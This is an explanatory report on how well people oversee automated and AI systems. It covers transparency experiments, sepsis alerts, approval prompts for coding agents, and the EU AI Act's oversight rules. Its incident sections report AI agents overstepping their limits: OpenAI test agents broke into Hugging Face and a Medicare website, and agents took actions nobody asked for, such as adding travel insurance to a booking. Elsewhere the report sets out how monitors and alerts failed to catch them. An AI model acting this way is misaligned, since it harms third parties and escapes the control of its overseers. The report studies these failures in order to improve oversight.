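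When the probability of a target, *p*, is 50%, any evidence that favours a target on balance is enough to report one. At 10% the evidence has to favour a target by 9 to 1, and at 1% by 99 to 1. A missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, so a screener should report on much weaker evidence than these ratios require, but rarity still makes her less willing to report. Planted images raise *p*. If a screener sees 200 bags an hour, planting an image in one bag in 100 gives her two an hour to find, and planting one in every ten gives her 20. She will probably also stop more innocent bags, because she will require less evidence for every bag.

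An experiment at NASA suggests that the idea can also apply to supervising automation. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 non-pilots land a simulated aircraft twice. About ten seconds before the first touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. In the second landing, a small plane flew across instead.

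| Who controlled the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled path and speed | 85% | 45% |
| Participant controlled path, automation controlled speed | 50% | 35% |
| Participant controlled path and speed | 75% | 70% |

The people who were only supervising improved most. They also rated the second landing as more mentally demanding, which fits the explanation that they had spare attention and had begun to use it. Those who flew by hand had little spare attention and barely improved. Practice may account for some of the change, because the experiment had no group that landed twice without a surprise the first time. The question about the runway was also a strong hint. People get much the same hint when they are told what they missed in a planted test.

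Almost half of the supervising group still missed the second event, which came a few minutes after the first. The effect may also be limited to events like the planted ones. In the simulator data that Wickens and colleagues pooled, an earlier failure was associated with fewer misses only for events outside the window. A screener who has practised on guns may likewise expect guns but not an unfamiliar kind of explosive. Planted events therefore need to vary and look real, or people will learn to spot the fakes.

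Tests of attention also have to be harmless. A fake gun on an X-ray screen delays the screener by a few seconds, but nobody could safely have sent a pedestrian in front of Uber's test vehicle to see whether the operator was paying attention. A company could flash a light on the dashboard and ask operators to respond, but that would train them to watch the dashboard rather than the road.

Where it is safe to plant events, employers can also use them to measure an overseer's miss rate, because they know the right answer to each one. A precise estimate takes many events. If an overseer misses 4 of 20, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere in the range 8–42%. If she misses 20 of 100, the range narrows to 13–29%. At two planted events an hour, collecting 100 would take 50 hours on watch.

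## Do displays that explain the automation improve oversight?

Overseers often want to know why automation does what it does. For example, people who checked an AI's grading asked for confidence scores and the reasons for each mark. Researchers use "transparency" to mean display information about what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In experiments, transparency usually makes people's decisions somewhat more accurate. But much of the gain comes from people accepting good advice more often, and there is far less evidence that explanations help them catch bad advice.

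### Three levels on a ship's bridge

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the most widely used model of transparency in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) traces it partly to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises the transparency model's own levels: Level 1 covers the system's goals, intentions and proposed actions, Level 2 covers the reasoning behind its advice, and Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are.

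A ship's collision-avoidance system could show all three. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, taught students two rules of navigation and then tested an aid of this kind on them. The ship approaching from the other's left has to give way, and it should pass behind the other. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship, 3.3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, is heading west at the same speed. The first ship has to give way, so its system recommends a turn of 30 degrees to the right.

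| Level | What the officer sees on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1: what the system is doing | Avoiding the ship to the right; turn 30 degrees right |
| 2: why | On the present course, the ships will pass 0.2 miles apart in 16 minutes; this ship must give way; one other vessel tracked |
| 3: what it expects | After the turn, the ships will pass 0.9 miles apart in 13 minutes, with this ship behind; assumes the other ship holds its course and speed |

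The 0.2 miles comes from the ships' relative position and speed. Seen from the first ship, the other moves west at 12 knots and south at 12 knots, so the smallest distance between them will be

|3.3 × 12 − 3 × 12| / √(12² + 12²) = 3.6 / 17.0 ≈ 0.2 nautical miles.

The screen does this calculation for the officer, but she can still check what went into it. Suppose the system has failed to detect a fishing boat off to the right. The Level 1 information doesn't reveal this. At Level 2, the screen shows that the system is tracking one vessel, so if she can see two from the window, she knows something is wrong. At Level 3, the screen could also show the planned track, which might run through the fishing boat's position.

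In each case she has to look at the sea as well as the screen. The model classifies the information on a display and does not cover how much of it a person takes in.

### Why the reviews disagree

Bhaskara found only five studies that varied the level of transparency. Showing the system's reasoning generally improved people's performance, but in some studies, adding still more information made it worse. Only one of the five measured situation awareness.

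Pharmer and colleagues cite a later systematic review by Koen van de Merwe and co-workers, which concluded that transparency generally helps. Its 17 controlled experiments covered responding to a system's proposals, supervising a system and only monitoring it. The reviewers saw a promising effect on awareness and performance, without extra mental workload, for the first two. They drew no such conclusion about only monitoring, which is what many overseers do for most of a shift.

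In 2023, Robert Sargent, Brandon Walters and Christopher Wickens combined experiments statistically. As Pharmer and colleagues report it, transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. By a common convention, these labels mean roughly 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. (Wickens co-wrote both papers.)

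A second meta-analysis from the same year was less encouraging. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because failing to find an average benefit doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose ten studies find an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is then 0.5 / √10, or about 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. That range includes both zero and a substantial benefit, so the studies could not rule out either.

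The reviews also covered different forms of transparency. Sargent and his co-workers included several, among them the raw data behind the advice, confidence ratings and instructions about how the algorithm works. Van de Merwe's team looked for displays that let people see into the automation, and reported a trend across studies instead of a single average. If some forms of transparency work and others don't, the average will depend heavily on which ones a reviewer includes.

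The choice of outcome measure matters just as much. "Accuracy" usually means the share of all decisions that were right, and the automation was right in most of those decisions.

### Separating the explanation from the recommendation

An explanation normally comes with a recommendation, which makes it hard to tell which of the two is helping. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia separated them in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 142 students had to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles, such as drones or robot boats, for each of 120 missions.

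The students compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily someone could spot them. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and route conditions such as traffic could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. The basic screen showed everything a student needed to work out the answer.

One group had only this basic information. A second group also saw bar charts of each vehicle's final scores. A third saw the charts and how the system calculated the scores, including which conditions it took into account and how much it added or subtracted for each. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendation was right 82.5% of the time.

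Students chose correctly on 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. The extra information raised accuracy by about half a standard deviation, or four to five percentage points, when students had a recommendation, but made no significant difference when they didn't. This suggests that the information is useful mainly for deciding whether to accept advice, though the evidence is weak because the difference between the two effects was not significant.

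The costs depended on how much of the working the system showed.

| Extra information | Average time for a correct decision | Self-rated workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51 |
| Final scores only | 19.9 seconds | 59 |
| Final scores and working | 15.7 seconds | 53 |

The fuller explanation took less effort to use than the partial one, so designers can't assume that explaining less will reduce the work. Students who saw only the final scores had to redo the sums to check them, while those who saw the working could look for a missing or wrong number. Gegoff and colleagues also credit the simple symbols in their design for the lower effort, and note that other experiments used more text or more complicated pictures.

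After each choice, students in the two groups with extra information also had to say whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers take it as a sign that people look at the information more closely when they have to decide for themselves. But at about one mission in 100, the difference is too small to give designers much reason to withhold recommendations.

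### Correct advice and incorrect advice

An overseer is most useful in cases where the automation is wrong. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, reported these cases separately. In their study, 131 students each did 200 missions of the same kind, half with a fuller explanation and half with a minimal one. The system's advice was correct 75% of the time.

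Students given the fuller explanation accepted correct advice more often but did not reject incorrect advice more often, although the explanation contained the evidence they needed to do so. For instance, if the system had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the map showed a rain symbol that was missing from the chart.

A formula shows how overall accuracy can hide this. Let *r* be the share of advice that is correct, *a* the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and *b* the share of incorrect advice that she rejects. If there are only two options,

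share of right decisions = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

When *r* is high, *b* has little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of advice is correct, and an explanation raises *a* by 5 percentage points but lowers *b* by 40. Overall accuracy still rises by half a percentage point (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5). A company that measured only overall accuracy would think the explanation had improved oversight, even though its overseers had become far worse at catching errors.

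The results of the Australian experiment were not as bad. The researchers found a greater bias towards agreeing with the automation, but the students may have been just as careful about bad advice as before. In signal detection theory, the measure of bias shifts whenever people accept more correct advice and treat incorrect advice the same way.

In the 2023 experiment reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, fuller explanations helped people reject incorrect advice when the automation was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. The researchers suspected that people with the more reliable system hadn't examined the explanations closely enough. This resembles automation complacency, and it means explanations may help least with the systems people are most inclined to trust.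 In 2021, Adella Bhaskara and co-workers found that more transparency led people to reject less of the incorrect advice.

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. When confidence was lower, they rejected more incorrect advice but also more correct advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the confidence ratings brought no overall benefit. They might help more where missing an error is much worse than making an unnecessary check.

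A fluent explanation written by an AI model can be harder to check than a bar chart. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model's responses. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

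| What people saw | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller explanation, 2024 vehicle experiment | Accepted more often | Rejected about as often |
| Lower confidence rating, 2024 vehicle experiment | Accepted less often | Rejected more often |
| Language model's explanation, Kim's experiment | Relied on more | Relied on more |

Explanations seem to improve oversight when they make errors easier to find. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanations could reduce people's reliance on wrong AI advice about solving a maze when the maze was hard and following the explanation took much less effort than solving it. Sources may help for a similar reason, since a reader can open one and see whether it supports the answer. A paragraph of plausible reasoning adds to what she has to read but may contain nothing she can check.

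In the 2025 vehicle experiment, students who saw the system's working rated their trust in it at 2.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.14 for those who saw only final scores. But Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between how much people said they trusted the aid and how often they followed it. A display that raises trust ratings may therefore have little effect on what overseers do, and the ratings are a poor substitute for counting the errors overseers catch.

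### Twenty-four Army aviators

The vehicle experiments gave students one decision at a time, but in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on four tasks at once: putting out warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on target and managing fuel levels. A computer model estimated their workload, and automation could take over a task when the estimate got too high.

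Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a "transparent" display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on or off. In the other two, an "opaque" display had only the switches. The researchers also varied the handover. With a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a task, and the aviator decided. With a forced handover, the system took over the task or gave it back without the aviator's approval.

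Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and made multitasking less efficient. They also say that the opaque display gave aviators better comprehension and projection, and they recommend it as the default for flying. However, their averages contradict much of this. The next table combines the two handover methods.

| Average result | Opaque display | Transparent display |
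|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Self-rated workload after the session, out of 100 | 61 | 61 |
| Comprehension questions, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection questions, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Only the comprehension scores favour the opaque display. The researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores before analysing them, so that higher numbers meant more workload, and someone may later have read them the wrong way round. That mistake can't explain the projection scores, which the researchers did not reverse. Either the table or the text must be wrong. Until the researchers resolve this, the study is not good evidence for either hiding information from pilots or showing it to them.

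The gaze data suggest that the panel drew some attention away from other tasks. With the transparent display, aviators returned their gaze to the tracking task about 19% less often and to the fuel task about 12% less often. Their average tracking scores were almost identical in both conditions, so any loss of attention did not visibly harm their tracking.

The type of handover had clearer effects. Comprehension scores averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated, and people tend to remember switches they pressed themselves. While the fuel task was automated, aviators spent 13% of their looking time on it with voluntary handovers and 26% with forced ones.

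Vogl and colleagues count looking less at an automated task as a benefit because they treat it as a sign of trust. For oversight, it could just as well be a loss. They had set the automation to perform at about 80% on most tasks, roughly a novice's level, so a sensible overseer would have kept checking it. The study did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes.

Bhaskara describes a model by Joseph Lyons that separates information about a system's task from information about how the system assesses the human. The Army panel mostly gave the second kind, showing aviators the computer's estimate of their workload. That estimate would not help a pilot check whether the automation had tuned the radio correctly. The panel also let aviators adjust how the automation made its decisions, so any difference between the displays could come from that extra control.

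### The price of reading an explanation

In the 2025 vehicle experiment, students with extra information took an average of 3.6 seconds longer to reach a correct decision than those without it. That delay is trivial for one mission, but the people who checked the AI's grading had only about 15 seconds per answer, and it would use up almost a quarter of that time. An overseer with so little time would have to skip some explanations or check fewer answers.

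Fuller explanations don't always slow decisions. In the 2024 experiment, students decided faster with the fuller explanation than with the minimal one, and rated their workload lower. However, they had a recommendation on every mission and no other task. In other work by the same group, explanations did not offset the harm from time pressure or a second task.

These experiments also gave people strong reasons to read the explanation. The 2025 participants had 35 minutes of training. After every mission with extra information, they had to judge whether that information was accurate, and then learned whether they were right. Few workplaces ask staff to judge the explanation as well as the decision, and even fewer can tell them the right answer within seconds.

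Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, came closer to ordinary conditions by letting people choose how much explanation they saw. In the first of two experiments, 73 students each did 50 missions with an assigned minimal explanation, 50 with an assigned fuller one, and 50 on which they chose between the two. The researchers hoped that people who asked for the fuller explanation would read it more carefully.

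Across the two experiments, students picked the fuller explanation on only 41% of missions. They picked it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. They were no more accurate when they had the choice than when the display was fixed. Even when everyone got the fuller explanation, it didn't improve accuracy in these experiments, but it did improve accuracy when Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all of the group's studies.

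The 41% may overstate how often people would choose the fuller version in a workplace. After people in a pilot study were reluctant to choose it, the researchers made sure that it appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen. Overseers would probably open an explanation less often if it took five seconds to load or covered what they were watching. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, though, participants asked for the fuller information on 68% of trials.

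One way to avoid this drawback is to explain the automation before work begins. Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance that their collision-avoidance aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. The students followed the aid more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier experiment, who had followed it 71% of the time although it was right 87% of the time. But the researchers had also changed the aid to take the rules into account, so the students may have followed it more because its advice now agreed with what they had been taught. Adding confidence ratings to the screen in the second experiment brought no benefit.

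An explanation given in advance can correct a general misunderstanding, such as the belief that an aid ignores the rules, but it can't alert an officer when the aid misses a particular fishing boat.

### What happens at work

Most participants in the Australian and collision-avoidance experiments were students who had learned the task that day. Studies with experts in ship navigation, nuclear plant control and the supervision of automated driving have generally supported transparency too, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. They add that experts often supervise a system that is already acting and have to decide whether to interrupt it, whereas the students responded to one piece of advice at a time. Adding explanations to a whole workplace can also change who does what, and an experiment on a single screen would miss the effects of that change.

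Error frequency is another large difference. In the vehicle experiments, advice was wrong on 17.5% to 25% of missions, so a student met a bad recommendation every few minutes. A hospital or bank would be unlikely to keep a system with that error rate. If advice is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an overseer may read hundreds of explanations without finding an error, which gives her less reason to read the next one.

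The benefit of explanations depends directly on how often people read them, and researchers know little about how often people still do so after months of use. Suppose overseers catch 40% of errors without reading an explanation and 80% after reading one. If they open explanations in 41% of cases, equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, they will catch about 56% of errors (0.41 × 80% + 0.59 × 40%). If they open them in 10% of cases, they will catch 44%. They would catch more by opening them mainly when the advice looked doubtful, but they were already more likely to catch those errors without an explanation. If people have to click to see an explanation, an employer can use the system's logs to measure how often they open it. If it is always on the screen, the employer would need an eye tracker to find out whether anyone looks at it.

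## Do displays and alerts reach the people who oversee AI systems today?

Hospitals, software teams and AI developers rely on people to catch AI systems' mistakes. The same questions apply to each: what did the system show, where and to whom, when did a person notice, and what happened next? Hospitals have used software to warn of sepsis for years, so they have one of the longest records of this oversight.

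### How accurate are sepsis warnings?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to estimate each patient's risk. One of the most common models comes from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version by August 2025.

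They tested that version on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold that would catch 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis. At those thresholds, 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7–14% for the first version. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or too few.

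At MetroHealth in Cleveland, these figures imply about 14 flagged patients a day, of whom about three would develop sepsis. Staff could probably check that many, but this counts each patient once, and a patient whose score stays high can trigger repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and found that one in every 24 to 69 was followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

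*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sepsis model performed much better when judged on each patient's highest score than on every score. The study measured how often the model scores a case of sepsis above a case without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 using every score. The share of alarms that were true fell from 14.5% to 4%. A nurse who gets an alert sees one score at one moment, so the lower figures are probably closer to what nurses experience.

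The 60% is also too high as a share of all sepsis cases. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless blood count results are available. The hospital therefore had no usable score to display for patients who developed sepsis before then, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the threshold there would catch only about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70).

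When the model was right, its first alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics or a test that suggested they suspected sepsis. That would give staff time to act if they noticed the alert. The study tested the model's predictions, and Wong and colleagues say it was not designed to show whether the model saves lives.

### Three ways to deliver the warning

Epic's model puts its alert in the patient's electronic record. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Doctors may have read some of the other 87% without clicking on them, or may already have been treating the patient. A hospital with only the click record can't tell these cases from alerts that nobody read.

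The clearest evidence on delivery comes from a trial at MetroHealth, published by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022. It included 598 emergency patients whom the first version of Epic's model had flagged. For about half, chosen at random, staff could see the warning and a pharmacist received a notification. These patients got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arriving, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The same fairly inaccurate model flagged both groups, so the gain came from delivering its output. The trial didn't test the on-screen warning alone, so much of the gain may be due to the pharmacist.

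At Duke University Hospital, a nurse from the rapid response team has instead watched a dashboard called Sepsis Watch since 2018 and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. The doctor doesn't have to look at a screen, but the warning depends on the nurse, much as a heart alarm depends on a telemetry watcher. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the programme in its early years and found that nurses had to work out when to call and how to raise the matter with a busy doctor.

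Wong and colleagues note that published accuracy figures for Sepsis Watch are generally better than those for Epic's model. A 2025 study by Bhargav Valan and colleagues tested the Sepsis Watch model at several other sites. Accuracy figures don't show how much the nurse's calls help, because a model can be accurate at a hospital that has no nurse to make them.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, also puts alerts in the patient record, but prompts a clinician to evaluate each one and enter whether she suspects sepsis. Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician evaluated within three hours got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than the rest. A companion study found that the death rate was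 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial, but its researchers didn't assign alerts at random. They compared patients whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians didn't. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and both could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but couldn't rule out every such difference.

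The 89% for TREWS and the 13% for Epic's model come from different hospitals, models and definitions of a response, so comparing them isn't enough to conclude that hospitals should require an answer to every alert. Requiring an answer gives the hospital a record of which alerts clinicians dealt with, but it doesn't guarantee that they thought about the answer, as the experience of software developers shows.

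### Approving an agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a person's computer. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has traditionally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. This prompt is a very well placed oversight display because it appears where the user is already working and the agent waits for an answer.

People often miss dangerous commands even when they are asked to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was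 about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

*d*′ measures how well a person tells faults from normal operation. If the testers rejected safe commands as rarely as Anthropic's users reject prompts in general (3%), their *d*′ would be about 0.8, lower than the 1.1 of the worse overseer in the earlier example. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people.

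The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and might have been more careful with their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its commands. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design, but plans also describe the work in terms a person can judge, which commands often don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine even though the user is approving whatever the script contains. The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents' handling of files and found that user review played a part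 in 105. In 80 of these, the agent acted without prompting the user, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both).

Many people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with these prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have either bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

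One possible compromise is to let users write their own rules so that they see fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this approach with an agent that tried seven actions beyond what the person had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance to a booking.

| Who decides | Overreaching actions that led to a prompt | Share of those prompts approved | Share of all overreaching actions carried out |
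|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 238 of 238 | 40% | 40% |
| Automatic mode | 308 of 308 | 46% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, with prompts where the rules require them | 199 of 245 | 67% | 60% |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but approved more of them. Their rules had already blocked 31 of the actions, so the remaining ones may have looked more acceptable. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent carried out more of its overreaching actions when people wrote rules, even counting the blocked ones. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the danger.

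Anthropic's solution is to have another AI model check each command. In August 2026, it began making this "auto mode" the default for individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test, so we can't tell from the 89% how well it distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones.

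With auto mode on, the user is told about a blocked command only if the agent asks for help, or if the check has blocked three commands in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Inspecting the finished work

If nobody approves each command, people have to catch mistakes in the finished work. Programmers usually submit work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before adding them to the main code. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents work overnight and leave finished pull requests for staff to review in the morning.

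Reviewers may struggle to keep up when developers use AI heavily. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, while reviews took 91% longer. These teams may also have differed from others in ways besides AI use. A reviewer with three hours for 12 pull requests can spend 15 minutes on each. If the number almost doubled, she would have less than eight minutes for each in the same three hours.

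In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the company Sonar published in January 2026, only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's record). Sonar sells tools for checking code, and developers may overstate how careful they are.

Experienced users seem to supervise Claude Code differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of attention than approving every command. The data don't measure how many problems they missed.

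Logs of an agent's work can also be too long to be useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It recommends showing users the important actions, any unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent accessed. Several participants said that agents had done more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace. A permission prompt can't reveal this, because the agent already has permission. To spot it, a reviewer needs to see her request alongside the agent's actions.

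None of these figures show how closely reviewers read the code or how many errors they catch. A company could measure both by planting errors in some pull requests, as airports do with fake threats in X-ray images, provided it removed the errors before the code went live.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. OpenAI's August technical report shows that people received alerts both before and after the attack.

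| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after an internal service failed | Responders took the service offline and replaced it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert to its staff | None |
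| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the connection |

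Information reached people in the company, but not in a form that led the right people to stop the tests. The delay had little to do with where the alerts appeared. On 27 June, the tool detected the activity, and the on-call staff investigated, correctly traced it to a test, and decided that the test could continue. An internal team had also seen agents get unauthorised internet access in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing in early July.

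Stopping the tests in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a different security flaw. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own reconstruction, made when it already knew what to look for. An alert also wouldn't have been enough if staff had again let the test continue. A new rule addresses this more directly. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, whereas previously the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it.

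Hugging Face apparently had a similar problem. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals' priority was not raised as it should have been, and nobody connected them in time.

### The Medicare portal

The second incident went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November.

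| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| From the access until OpenAI's security team had recorded it, by 12 August | 55 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security staff saw it | 1.5 days |
| From then until the prime minister's office heard, on 19 September | 8 days |

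OpenAI found the access during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Neither OpenAI's public statements nor Information Age's account of the messages mentions an alert at OpenAI or the agency in June. That leaves open whether no system raised an alert or someone dismissed one. The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the incident but did not release the findings when it accepted the 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

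ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then sent its warning to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The hoaxes gave it the same weakness as an alarm that is usually false. A daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, but finding it took almost 36.

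The inbox accounted for less than 2% of the total delay. Checking it every hour would have saved a day and a half at most, whereas detecting the access when it happened could have saved almost eight weeks. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. This could shorten the 29 days between discovery and notification, but a company would still have to notice an incident before it could report it.

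### What Article 14 requires

The high-risk systems that need human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act include many used in recruitment, education, policing and medical devices. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable "human-machine interface tools". The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate, to:

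- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the temptation to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

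No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

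Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's output and act on it, so a display alone is not enough. But most of its requirements concern what the system enables people to do. It sets no maximum miss rate, and it doesn't require developers to measure whether overseers look at the display. A company could supply a clear dashboard, a training course and a stop button without any evidence that someone would notice a fault. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

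The rules go further for some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the system's logs must record who they were. These records show that someone took part in the check, but not how carefully they did it.

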